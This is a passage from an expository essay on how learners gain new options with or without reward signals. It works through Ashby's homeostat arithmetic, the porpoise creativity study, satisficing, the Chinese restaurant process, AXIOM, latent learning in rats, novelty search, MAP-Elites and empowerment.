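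Search time depends heavily on what the evaluative signal measures. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, considers a problem with 1,000 components, each of which can take 100 values. A machine that can test only complete combinations has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ of them to search, but one that can test each component separately has only 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 values to search, which takes a little over a day at one per second.

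The arithmetic is easier to follow if each part has only two states, one right and one wrong, and the machine resets parts by tossing a fair coin.

| What the signal reports | Procedure | Average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all 1,000 parts are right | Reset every part until all are right at once | 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹ |
| Whether the part under test is right | Reset one part until it is right, then go on to the next | 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 |
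| Which of the 1,000 parts are right | Keep every part that is right and reset the others | About 11 |

In the last procedure, about 500 parts are wrong after the first round, 250 after the second, and about one after the tenth.

All three signals apply the same standard, but they carry very different amounts of information. Specifying the right state of 1,000 two-state parts takes 1,000 bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A signal that reports only whether every part is right carries almost no information per report, because the answer is almost always a predictable "no". A report on a single part carries one bit, and a report on every part carries 1,000. Ashby points out that, in general, selection is most efficient when "accept" and "reject" are equally likely.

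The coin-tossing procedures don't use all the information they get. When a part has only two states, learning that one is wrong also reveals that the other is right. A machine that used this would need only 1,000 tests in the second case, and in the third it could correct every mistake after one round.

The content of an evaluative signal therefore matters, as well as its presence. A machine with 1,000 parts that receives a signal only for total success would do no better, in any realistic length of time, than one that receives no signal.

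The more informative signals are available only if each part can be right or wrong independently of the others, and Ashby gives reasons to doubt that this is usually so. For example, no tongue movement is wrong in itself, because the same movement is harmless when the teeth are parting and painful when they are closing. In the later paper he says there is reason to believe that social and economic problems often divide into partly independent sub-problems, but he acknowledges that nobody had explored the question adequately.

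### The porpoise that had to do something new

A signal can also give information about past behavior without specifying what to do next. Karen Pryor, Richard Haag and Joseph O'Reilly used such a signal in *The Creative Porpoise* (1969), a study of two rough-toothed porpoises at Sea Life Park in Hawaii. When a porpoise made the movement being rewarded, the trainers blew a whistle and then gave it a fish. They rewarded a different movement in each session, so repeating one from an earlier session earned nothing.

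They first did this with a porpoise called Malia in the park's public shows, to demonstrate how training begins. She soon ran out of familiar movements, and after some days she began to produce ones the trainers had not seen before, such as gliding with her tail out of the water and skidding along the tank floor. They then repeated the procedure with a second porpoise, Hou, and kept a full record. For about fifteen sessions, Hou mostly repeated whatever had last earned her a fish and only occasionally did something different. Then, in a single session, she offered a range of movements, four of them new.

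Bateson took this as evidence that Hou had learned something about the series of sessions. Within a session, she got a fish for the right movement. In the next session that movement was wrong, so learning one more movement could never solve the problem for long. She had to discover that each session rewarded something the earlier ones had not. Bateson also reports that the trainers often broke their own rule and gave her fish she hadn't earned, because being repeatedly wrong upset her and they wanted to keep her cooperation. He thought such an experience can cause real distress in a mammal but may promote creativity if the animal can withstand it.

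The fish was clearly a success signal, but an unusual one, because whether a movement counted as a success depended on what the animal had done before. The lack of a fish worked somewhat like the homeostat's relay. When the old behaviour no longer brought a fish, the animal began to vary what it did.

But the study doesn't show how much of the novelty depended on rewarding it. No comparison animal received as many fish regardless of what it did, and a frustrated or excited porpoise might make odd movements anyway. The unearned fish make the effect of the rewards even harder to judge. The trainers also counted movements as new if they hadn't seen them before, so some may already have been available to the porpoises.

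### Searching when nothing is good enough

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed a similar rule for people and organisations, which he called "satisficing". A person accepts an option that meets her aspiration level, the standard she counts as good enough, and starts to search for new options when none she knows about meets it. He also expected aspirations to fall when a search keeps failing and to rise when good options are easy to find.

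Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, give a mathematical version of the rule. For someone who faces the same decision repeatedly, the score of an act *a* is

*U*(*a*) = Σ [*u*(*r*) − *H*],

where the sum runs over all the occasions on which she has chosen *a*, *u*(*r*) is the value of the result each time, and *H* is her aspiration level. An act that she has never tried has a score of zero. Since she always chooses the act with the highest score, she tries something new only when everything she has tried has a negative score.

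Suppose a commuter aims to get to work in 40 minutes and scores each route by the total minutes it has saved against that target. If her usual route takes 38 minutes, its score rises by 2 every morning, and she will never try another route, even if one would take only 25 minutes. If her usual route takes 45 minutes, its score is −5 after the first trip, and she will try another route the next morning. People who satisfice, like the commuter with the 38-minute route, could gain from a disruption such as the 2014 Underground strike.

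So far the aspiration level has stayed fixed. Gilboa and Schmeidler let it move gradually towards the best average result the person has achieved, which they call being "realistic". Someone who is only realistic may choose a poor act forever, because her aspiration level can fall to that act's average result. They therefore add "ambition", which means that she raises her aspiration level above her best average from time to time, but less and less often. They prove that if she never stops doing this, then with probability 1 she will eventually choose the best acts almost all of the time.

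A search can thus end because the person finds something better or because her standard falls. In the second case, a failure signal can stop although nothing has improved. A designer can avoid this by preventing the system from changing its standard. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes an example, a control architecture called AERA that adds components to itself and deletes those that perform poorly. Its designers excluded the management of its motivations from rewriting, because a system that could rewrite it might escape their constraints.

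Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule explains when someone looks for a new option, but not where new options come from. The options form a finite set that is available from the start, and a "new" option is only one the person hasn't tried yet. The homeostat has the same limitation, since Ashby wired in every position of its switches.

### Pask's electrochemical ear

Peter Cariani's *To Evolve an Ear* (1993) discusses a device that the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask built in the late 1950s without wiring in its alternatives. Pask put electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate, an iron salt, dissolved in acid. When he passed a current between them, threads of iron grew through the liquid. The acid dissolved threads that carried too little current. Because the threads conducted electricity, each one changed where the current flowed, and so where other threads could grow.

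To train the device, Pask played sounds near it and supplied more current when its electrical behaviour changed in response. Threads that happened to make the device sensitive to sound therefore tended to survive, while others dissolved. He reported that in about half a day it grew a structure that could distinguish between tones of roughly 50 and 100 cycles per second. He also reported growing one that responded to magnetic fields.

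Cariani is interested in the sensor. In most learning machines, a designer decides what the machine can detect, and the machine learns what to do with those inputs. Pask's device had no microphone, and nobody had specified which arrangement of iron threads would act as one. If his report is accurate, the device became able to distinguish between two sounds.

The process depended on reward, however. Without it, threads would still have grown and dissolved, and some might have responded to vibrations by chance, but nothing would have favoured those threads over the rest. Pask chose sensitivity to sound as the criterion for success, though he didn't decide how the device would achieve it. The evidence is also thin and comes mainly from his own brief reports.

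### Ran's stress-gated model

Ashby set the limit on the magnets, the trainers decided what earned a fish, and Pask chose what to reward. The physicist Sheng Ran (2026), in *Learning Beyond Optimization*, proposes a system that has no objective of this sort and restructures itself according to the "intrinsic health" of its own activity. The model has a fast part and a slow part:

d*x*/d*t* = −∇*V*(*x*; *θ*) + *η*(*t*)

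d*θ*/d*t* = *m*(*t*) · *g*(*x*, *θ*)

The first equation resembles a ball rolling around a hilly landscape. The ball's position *x* is the current state of the system's "thinking", *V* is the landscape, and *η* is random jostling. The structure *θ* determines the shape of the landscape. In the second equation, *g* specifies how the structure changes and *m* controls whether it changes at all. That depends on a quantity *Z*, which Ran calls stress:

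d*Z*/d*t* = Φ(*Q*) + Ψ(*m*, Δ*θ*) − *γZ*

*Q* stands for measures of the system's health, which Φ converts into stress. Ψ adds a penalty for changing the structure, and the last term makes stress fade over time. In the simplest version, *m* is 1 when *Z* is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. This system has the same two loops as the homeostat, but stress has to accumulate before it sets off a change, so a brief lapse may not cause one.

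Ran proposes three measures of health.

| Measure | Formula | What makes it high |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | *F* = exp(−*λ* Tr Σ) | The state has hardly varied recently. Tr Σ is its total variance over a recent period, and *F* reaches 1 when this is zero |
| Non-ergodicity | *E* = *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) | The places the state has visited, *p*, differ from a reference distribution, *q*. If there are four equally weighted valleys, *E* is 0 when the state spends equal time in each and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 when it stays in one |
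| Irreversibility | *R* = ln(*P*(forward) / *P*(backward)) | The path taken is much more probable than the same path in reverse |

To test the idea, Ran simulates a small network. Its state *x* is a list of numbers that influence one another through a table of connections, *W*:

*x*(*t*+1) = (1 − *α*)*x*(*t*) + *α* tanh(*Wx*(*t*)) + *ση*(*t*)

At each step the program computes a "badness" score. The core of the score is the product of two factors, one for moving unusually slowly and one for lacking a stable average pattern. Stress is a running average of total badness, *B*, which includes the costs of changing the connections:

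*Z*(*t*+1) = (1 − *λ*)*Z*(*t*) + *λB*(*t*)

When stress crosses the threshold, *W* begins to move in small steps towards a target: *W* ← (1 − *ε*)*W* + *εW*_target. The program calculates the target from recent correlations between the elements of *x*. Ashby's switches moved to random settings, whereas this rule strengthens relationships that have recently appeared in the network.

The network received no data and had no task. Stress repeatedly built up, set off a burst of changes, and then declined over hundreds of steps. Between bursts, the overall size of *W* stayed nearly constant. In a comparison run where *W* could change all the time, it drifted continuously. Ran concludes that stress organises the network's changes into repeatable episodes of learning.

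The simulation gives only weak support for this. Bursts start when stress is high, so records lined up by burst onset will tend to show a stress peak there even if changing *W* has no effect on stress. In the comparison run, Ran lined up the records at arbitrary moments, where one wouldn't expect a peak. The stable periods are also built in, because *W* can't change between bursts. A better test would trigger bursts in the same way but leave *W* unchanged, to see whether stress declines anyway. It might well, because the program measures slowness and lack of pattern against running baselines, and badness can fall as the baselines adjust, much as a satisficer's disappointment can fade when her aspirations drop.

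The simulation also does not show that the network gained any alternatives, because Ran tracks the size of *W* rather than which patterns the network can settle into.

The model also relies on evaluation, despite having no external task, because its freezing measure treats more movement as better and less as worse. A homeostat whose magnets have come to rest at the centre has zero variance, so its freezing score would be 1, the worst possible, although Ashby considers this state a success. Stillness is not inherently good or bad, and in each case the designer chose the standard for judging it.

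Ran's two versions of health conflict in a similar way. In the general theory, non-ergodicity penalises a state for staying in one region. In the simulation, the program penalises the network for lacking a stable average pattern, but a network that stays in one region is likely to have one. Ran presents the second version as an approximation of the first, but the two can favour opposite behaviour. The simulation also leaves out irreversibility.

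Ran could reply that the model has no objective in a narrower sense, because it doesn't continuously optimise anything. Ran criticises earlier attempts to do without external goals for replacing them with another quantity to minimise, such as prediction error. The stress model does differ from ordinary training, because stress determines when *W* changes and recent correlations determine the direction of the change. But the program also tests whether the revision is working. Shortly after a burst begins, it checks whether stress has fallen by a set amount, and it ends the burst early if stress hasn't fallen that far and is still above the threshold.

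In the comparison run, where stress no longer controlled the changes, *W* kept changing, much as the homeostat's switches would if the relay were stuck closed. Stress and badness still stayed within bounds. In this model, then, the evaluative signal is needed for the changes to pause, but not for the network to reorganise or to keep stress and badness bounded.

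## New categories and hypotheses from data without reward

Ashby's homeostat and Pryor's porpoises changed what they did when something had gone wrong. A learner can also gain alternatives just by taking in data. The program that sorts photos into cats and dogs can open a third category without first failing at anything or being told afterwards that the new category was a good idea. It only needs a rule for when to open one, and one of the best-known such rules in statistics does not depend on what is in the photos.

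### The Chinese restaurant process

Imagine customers entering a restaurant one at a time and choosing where to sit. The customers are items of data and the tables are categories. The restaurant has infinitely many tables, and *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2011) traces the image to the seemingly infinite seating of Chinese restaurants in San Francisco. When customer *i* arrives, *i* − 1 people are already seated. She chooses as follows:

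- She joins a table where *N* people are sitting with probability *N* / (*a* + *i* − 1).
- She opens a new table with probability *a* / (*a* + *i* − 1).

The number *a* controls how readily new tables open. If *a* = 1, the first customer is certain to open a table, the second has a chance of 1/2, the third 1/3 and the thousandth 1/1,000. The expected number of tables is the sum of these chances, about 2.9 after ten customers, 5.2 after a hundred and 7.5 after a thousand. The expected number keeps growing, but more and more slowly. *Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (2012) notes that the number of categories grows like *a* times the natural logarithm of the number of items. With *a* = 5, a thousand items would produce about 27 categories.

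A learner that follows this rule revises its choice space, because later items can join categories that earlier items could not, and it does so without any evaluative signal. But the rule ignores the content of the items. It would sort a thousand copies of the same cat photo into 7.5 categories on average, the same number as for photos of a thousand different species.

The rule's infinite supply of tables also fits Perfors's distinction between latent and explicit hypotheses. The tutorial says the method "finesses" the choice of how many categories there are by assuming infinitely many, only a few of which have been used for the data so far. Fodor could say that the learner had all these categories from the start, but only the occupied ones have members to compare a new photo with.

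### How fit to the data limits growth

Statisticians rarely use the process by itself. *A survey on Bayesian inference for Gaussian mixture model* (2021) describes it as a prior, a set of probabilities for possible groupings that the learner updates on the data. Each existing category has a weight of *N* times the probability of the new item given that category's current members. A new category has a weight of *a* times the probability of the item under a category with no members.

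Suppose the program has sorted 60 cats and 39 dogs, *a* is 1, and the next photo shows a fox. Before the program processes the photo, the chance of a new category is 1 in 100. If the cat category gives the photo a probability of 0.0001, the dog category 0.001 and an empty category 0.05, the three weights are 0.006, 0.039 and 0.05. The chance of a new category is now 0.05 / 0.095, or about 53%, even though no one has rewarded the program or told it that foxes exist.

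If the program judged hypotheses only by fit, it would do best to give each photo its own category. Bayesian methods avoid this by using the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over every setting a hypothesis allows, weighted by each setting's prior probability. A hypothesis with more categories has more settings, and most of them usually predict the data badly, which lowers the average.

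The marginal likelihood is easy to calculate for coin tosses. Someone makes ten tosses and then ten more, and we want to know whether she used the same coin both times. If we assume beforehand that every bias (probability of landing heads) is equally likely, a particular sequence with *h* heads and *t* tails has a marginal likelihood of *h*! *t*! / (*h* + *t* + 1)!. The table compares the marginal likelihood with the fit of the best single setting under each hypothesis.

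| Heads in the two batches of ten | Best-fitting biases favour | Marginal likelihood favours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | Neither | One coin, by 2.0 to 1 |
| 6 and 4 | Two coins, by 1.5 to 1 | One coin, by 1.4 to 1 |
| 9 and 1 | Two coins, by about 1,570 to 1 | Two coins, by about 320 to 1 |

In the second row, two coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.4 fit the tosses better than any single coin. But the average for the two-coin hypothesis covers every possible pair, including pairs such as 0.2 and 0.9 that would hardly ever produce these results. Averaging therefore penalises a needless category without a separate rule in favour of simplicity, though the size of the penalty depends on the prior, which the modeller chooses.

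### The same urn with a success signal

The mathematician Fred Hoppe's urn model restates the restaurant rule in a form that allows a success signal to be added for comparison. As Ventura explains in *Signaling in an Unknown World*, the urn starts with one black ball. Anyone who draws the black ball puts it back along with a ball of a new colour. Anyone who draws a coloured ball puts it back with another of the same colour. The urn holds *i* balls before draw *i*, and only one is black, so the chance of a new colour is 1/*i*, as in the restaurant with *a* = 1.

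Alexander, Skyrms and Zabell (2012), in *Inventing new signals*, put this urn into a game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players win if the receiver chooses it. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, gives an example in which the players need more signals. With three equally likely states but only two signals, they can win at most two thirds of the time, however well they learn to use the signals.

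In Ventura's description of the model, the sender has a separate urn for each state, and a round goes like this:

1. The sender sees the state and draws a ball from its urn. A coloured ball stands for a known signal, and the black ball means that she invents a new one.
2. The receiver draws an act from his urn for that signal. For a new signal, he starts a new urn in which every act is equally likely.
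3. If the act is correct, the sender adds a ball of the signal's colour to her urn and the receiver adds a ball for the act. This is how a new signal joins the repertoire.
4. If the act is wrong, neither player adds anything, and a newly invented signal is lost.

With three acts, a new signal has a one in three chance of surviving its first use. The black ball always stays in the urn, so invention never stops completely.

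Alexander and colleagues point out that without invention, the model becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed set of signals. They also point out that it becomes the Chinese restaurant process if the players reinforce every act in every state, correct or not. The sender then still invents signals and keeps them all, but nothing favours the receiver's correct responses over his mistakes. The success signal therefore makes new signals useful for winning the game, but they can appear and remain without it.

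Their main finding about invention is that it helps players avoid "pooling", in which the sender uses the same signal for several states and the receiver can't tell them apart. Suppose one call stands for both snakes and leopards, and the receiver always responds as if to a snake. That response has been reinforced for years, but no response to a new call has been reinforced yet. If the sender invents a call when she sees a leopard and the receiver happens to climb a tree, both players reinforce it, and the two dangers begin to have separate calls. Players don't need this help in the simplest version of the game, which has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. Skyrms reports a proof by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues that reinforcement alone leads to perfect signalling in this version with probability 1.

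Players who keep inventing signals can end up with many they never use, so Alexander and colleagues also let them forget. Ventura compares two of their rules, both of which pick one of the sender's urns at random and remove a ball from it. The first rule picks any ball, so it mostly removes balls of common colours, and unused signals accumulate. The second picks a colour first and then removes one ball of that colour, so it removes balls of rare colours more often, which improves the players' efficiency. But in *Learning to signal in a dynamic world*, players failed to learn to signal, with or without forgetting, when the pairing of states and correct acts changed over time.

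### AXIOM, a world model that grows as it plays

Stephen Grossberg introduced adaptive resonance theory in 1976 to explain how a brain could learn new categories without overwriting old ones. He and Gail Carpenter developed it into a series of working neural networks that open a new category when no existing one fits. In the version for features that are either on or off, the network finds the category that responds most strongly to an input and calculates what share of the input's active features also appear in that category's template. If the share reaches a threshold called "vigilance", the input joins the category. If not, the network tries the next category, and if none passes, it opens a new one. An input that shares seven of its ten active features with a template would join that category at a vigilance of 0.6, but not at 0.8. The test involves no reward, though an engineer has to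 choose the vigilance.

*AXIOM* (2025) introduces a system of the same name that applies a similar test to video games. The system has four models, each describing an aspect of a game with a growing list of components.

| Model | What one component represents |
|---|---|
| Slot | An object, as a patch of pixels with a position, a size and a colour |
| Identity | A type of object, defined by colour and shape |
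| Transition | A pattern of motion, such as a ball in free flight |
| Recurrent | A kind of situation, including what is nearby, what the player does, how the object then moves and what reward follows |

All four models grow in the same way. When a new item of data *y* arrives, AXIOM calculates how well each existing component predicts it, as an expected log probability. It then compares the best score with a threshold,

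*τ* = log *p*₀(*y*) + log *α*,

where *p*₀(*y*) is the probability that an empty component would give the item and *α* plays the same role as *a* in the restaurant. If the best score reaches the threshold, the item goes to that component. If it falls short, AXIOM opens a new one, unless the model has reached its maximum size. The rule is a version of the Chinese restaurant process without the randomness, in which fit decides every case.

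This produces many components that each describe a single event, so every 500 frames AXIOM samples components of the recurrent model and tries merging similar ones. If several components each record the ball hitting the bottom of the screen and the player losing a point, merging them can produce the general rule that the player loses a point wherever the ball hits the bottom. To choose actions, AXIOM simulates possible futures and looks for those that should bring reward or new information about the game.

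The researchers tested it on ten simple games, with 10,000 steps of play in each and ten runs per game. They compared it with BBF and DreamerV3, two neural-network systems known for learning quickly. The table gives average total reward in six of the games.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 |
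| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 |

AXIOM had the highest average of the three systems in six of the ten games and tied for the highest in two. It had the lowest average in Drive and Cross, although the paper says it matched or beat both competitors in every game. Merging helped a great deal in Gold and Hunt but hurt performance in Cross, where the paper suggests that early merging discouraged exploration.

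AXIOM's growth rule for objects, types and motions does not use reward, but reward affects the system in three other ways. The recurrent model predicts reward along with other variables, so an unexpected loss of a point can open a new component, just as an unexpected bounce can. A merge has to improve a score calculated from the distributions over reward and the next pattern of motion. The planner seeks reward, which influences where the player goes and therefore what data the models receive.

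The recurrent model uses reward only as data to fit. A component that correctly predicts losing a point fits as well as one that correctly predicts gaining a point, while the planner ranks the gain higher. The paper's main comparisons remove merging, the search for information and the learning of interaction distances, but not reward, so they don't show how the components would differ without it. One could find out by hiding the reward from AXIOM while it plays at random, then testing how useful its components are.

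One experiment suggests that new types can fit the data well without being useful. Halfway through a game, the researchers changed the colours of all the objects. AXIOM created new types for them and had to relearn how they moved, which lowered its score slightly for a while. The new types fit the data because the objects looked different, but they were unnecessary for playing the game because the objects behaved as before. When the researchers prepared AXIOM for possible colour changes, so that it identified the changed objects by shape alone, its performance recovered.

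### Becoming aware of a new possibility

AXIOM and the photo program can open new categories because they reserve some probability for an item that fits none of the existing ones. A person who has never thought of a possibility has reserved none for it, so Bayes' rule can't help her, for the same reason it gave 0/0 when the green jellybean appeared.

She needs what decision theorists call a growth in awareness. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) describes how people should revise their beliefs when they discover new acts or consequences. In this framework, a state of the world specifies what each act would lead to. Two acts with two possible consequences give four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine.

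Their rule keeps the ratios between the old probabilities. Suppose someone hears an animal in her garden at night and gives a probability of 0.6 to a cat and 0.4 to a dog. She then learns that foxes live nearby and gives a fox a probability of 0.1. She divides the remaining 0.9 in the old ratio of 3 to 2, so the cat gets 0.54 and the dog 0.36. The name "reverse Bayesianism" fits because ordinary conditioning undoes the change. If she later rules out the fox, she divides 0.54 and 0.36 by 0.9 and returns to 0.6 and 0.4.

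The rule only keeps her old beliefs consistent with her new ones. It doesn't require the new possibility to have succeeded at anything, or even to fit any data. It also doesn't explain where the idea of a fox came from or why it should get 0.1 rather than 0.3.

The main objection is that a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. If she suspected a dog because she heard barking, a fox explains the barking too, so most of the fox's probability should come from the dog's. She might reasonably end up with 0.58 for the cat, 0.32 for the dog and 0.1 for the fox, which changes the old ratio. One could reply that the rule covers only becoming aware of foxes, and that reconsidering her evidence is a separate step. But if the discovery itself gives her the reason to reconsider, it is hard to see what use the rule is on its own. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø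 (2020) later developed a more general version, which allows a discovery to rule out states that once seemed possible.

### Rats that learned a maze before finding food

Psychologists argued over learning without reward long before these models existed. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. The first group found food at the end every day and steadily improved. The second never found food and improved little. The third found none until day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12 the third group did as well as the first.

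Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the first ten days but had no reason to show it until there was food in the maze. This is now called latent learning. If so, the rats' choice space had grown without a food reward. By day 12 they could reliably take an efficient route, while a rat new to the maze would have had to find one by trial and error.

However, the first ten days may not have been free of reward. *Tell me why* attributes the second group's small improvement to the small reward of getting out of the maze. If the third group's rats got the same reward, it could have taught them something about the way to the exit, but it can't by itself explain why they improved so suddenly once there was food.

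*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* discusses a later experiment by Karn and Munn, in which the kind of early experience rats had significantly affected their later learning. Before the rewarded trials, some rats only got used to confinement, while others explored the maze for five days. In one group, each run ended when the rat reached the empty spot that would later hold the food, which may have marked that spot as important.

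In a more recent experiment, mice spent ten days in a virtual corridor without reward. According to *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, they later learned a rewarded task faster than mice without this experience. This supports the view that animals learn something useful from unrewarded experience, but faster learning alone doesn't show whether the mice formed new categories or got better at using old ones.

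Tolman also proposed that rats form a "cognitive map", which would let them take routes they had never tried. He and his colleagues tested this with the sunburst maze, in which rats learned a winding path to food and then had to find a shortcut when the path was blocked. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis, found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcutting. In the original experiment, a lamp also stood behind the food, so a rat could have walked towards the light without having a map. There is therefore better evidence that rats learn routes they have travelled without food than that this learning lets them find new ones.

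### Whether fit to data is an evaluation of success

There is a good case that fit is a kind of evaluation, and if it is, growth from data is not growth without evaluation. AXIOM scores how well each of its components fits an item, assigns the item to the best one, and creates a new component when even the best does not fit well enough. The data also supply something like a correct answer, which corrects the learner even though nobody has to write it down. When AXIOM predicts where a ball will be in the next frame, that frame shows whether it was right, much as a label shows whether the photo program was right to call an animal a dog.

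The opposing case begins with Bayes' rule. When the friend draws a yellow jellybean and the probability of bag B rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the learner has worked out what her assumptions imply, given the bean. She has not succeeded at anything, and the hypothesis of bag A has not failed a test, since she still gives it a probability of 1/3. If every such calculation counted as an evaluation of success, no learner could respond to evidence without one, and that definition would again settle the question.

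Both cases are persuasive because a learner can use fit in two ways. Some learners keep every hypothesis and use fit only to adjust the probabilities. AXIOM also uses it to decide what enters its repertoire, and adaptive resonance theory does the same with its vigilance test. Fit is then a measure of whether a component is accurate enough, so it is hard to deny that it is an evaluative signal.

But accuracy is success only for a learner whose task is to predict. A forecaster who correctly predicts no rain has succeeded, but a farmer who makes the same prediction still has crops dying from lack of water.

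## New behaviours found by novelty, diversity and control

A photo program that adds a category for foxes can recognise more, but it gains no new behaviours. To gain them, a system has to try things out, and unless it keeps everything it tries, it needs a way to choose what to keep. Without a task, it can't choose by success, so researchers have built systems that score their own behaviour by how new it is, how easy it is to distinguish from the system's other behaviours, or how much control it gives.

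### Novelty search

An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a population of candidates, such as neural networks that control a robot, scores each one on a task, and breeds the next generation from the best. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, replace the task score with a measure of novelty:

*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, *μ*ᵢ)

Here *x* is the candidate's behaviour, and the sum runs over its *k* nearest neighbours, *μ*ᵢ, among the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours. If the score passes a threshold, the new behaviour joins the archive. Suppose a robot's behaviour is the point where it stops, *k* is 2, and earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 8). A robot that stops at (6, 0) is 5 and 6 units from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 5.5. One that stops at (3, 3) is 1 and about 4.2 units from its two, so it scores about 2.6.

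Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of selecting simulated robots in two mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. Ordinary evolution scored each robot by how near the goal it finished. In the harder maze, a robot has to move well away from the goal before it can reach it, so this score favours robots that get stuck in the dead ends. Novelty search scored each robot by how far it finished from where others had finished. The third method selected robots at random. Each method had 40 runs in each maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run.

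| What the program selected for | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Even in the easier maze, novelty search was about three times as fast as ordinary evolution, taking an average of 18,274 robots to reach its first success, compared with 56,334. A robot earns a low novelty score if it stops in a dead end where several others have already stopped, so the population spreads into the rest of the maze.

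The robots could sense the direction of the goal, but nothing rewarded them for approaching it. The only success signal was a check that ended the run when a robot reached the goal. Without this check, novelty search would have produced the same robots up to that point, but nobody would have known that one of them had solved the maze.

The archive helps stop the search from returning to behaviours it has already found. *BR-NS* (2021) warns that the search can cycle if the archive is too small and behaviour has many dimensions. But when Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to 250 behaviours, novelty search still solved the harder maze in all 40 runs.

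### The designer's description of behaviour

Novelty search ignores the goal, but the people who set it up used their knowledge of the goal to do so. Two robots hardly ever behave in exactly the same way, so the experimenter has to decide which differences count. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its final position because the task was to reach a certain place. *Agent Spaces* (2021) notes that Lehman and Stanley embrace the subjectivity of this choice. *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (2013) likewise advises experimenters to describe behaviour by features they consider relevant to the task. The choice of *k* can also depend on success. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) tested different values in its mazes and settled on 15 for three of them and 10 for the hardest.

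One could object that the designer has therefore done the evaluating in advance. Lehman and Stanley's variations on the harder maze help test this objection.

| Description of a robot's behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Final position | Solved in 39 of 40 runs, after 35,109 robots on average |
| Position at 200 moments during the run | No significant loss of performance |
| Final position, to the nearest square of a 4 × 4 grid | Solved after 117,107 robots on average |
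| Final distance from the goal | Solved in 11 of 40 runs |

The last row counts against the strongest version of the objection. Describing robots by their distance from the goal gave the worst result, even though ordinary evolution uses that distance as its score and it therefore carries the most direct information about success. Under this description, robots in quite different parts of the maze count as identical if they are equally far from the goal, so the search can miss a robot that has found the right corridor.

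Describing robots by their final position works better because it separates behaviours that lead to different places, without ranking those places. The designer has still judged which differences between behaviours are relevant. That judgement is less than a standard of success, but it helps a good deal. A designer who described robots by how often they turned left would have had no reason to expect a solution.

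The maze's outer walls also helped novelty search. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could earn novelty by wandering off across empty ground, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Ordinary evolution, which scored robots on the task, did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) notes more generally that novelty search can do poorly if the space of behaviours is vast or has dimensions unrelated to the task, and adds a task score to compensate.

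Another response is to have the program learn how to describe behaviour, as in *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021). The designer no longer has to specify the features by hand, but still chooses what the program observes and how it learns to compress those observations.

### MAP-Elites and the return of success

Novelty search doesn't care how well a robot does anything. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune proposed MAP-Elites, which looks for behaviours that are both different and good. For a robot arm, it could work like this:

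1. The designer divides the table top into cells, according to where the hand ends up, and picks a measure of quality, such as low energy use.
2. The program selects a stored movement at random and alters it slightly.
3. It runs the altered movement and finds the cell where the hand ended up.
4. If that cell is empty, it stores the movement there. If the cell already holds a movement, it keeps the one that uses less energy.

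The result is a map with the best known movement for each cell. A movement of any quality can enter an empty cell, so even a wasteful way of reaching a new spot enlarges the repertoire. Quality matters only when two movements fall in the same cell. If the program ignored quality and kept whichever movement came first, it could still fill the map, though perhaps in a different order, and many of the movements would be clumsy. The evaluative signal in MAP-Elites therefore mostly improves the alternatives, and the number of cells limits how many there can be.

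Objectives can still be useful in deceptive problems. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) divides a maze into regions and adds up a robot's progress towards the goal separately in each, so that four quadrants give four objectives. It then uses lexicase selection, which compares candidates on one objective at a time. Performance improved with the number of objectives, and with 16 or 64 the method outperformed MAP-Elites. Ordinary evolution may therefore struggle partly because it compresses everything a robot does into one number. Ashby's machine with 1,000 parts had a similar problem when its signal showed only whether all of them were right.

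### Empowerment

A robot can also look for situations in which it has many options. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this, which they called empowerment:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

*A* is a sequence of actions of a given length, and *S*′ is the state that follows. *I* is their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, including random ones. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of different states the sequences can lead to.

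Consider a robot on a grid that can stay where it is or move one cell north, south, east or west.

| Position | Cells within one move | Empowerment | Cells within two moves | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside a wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
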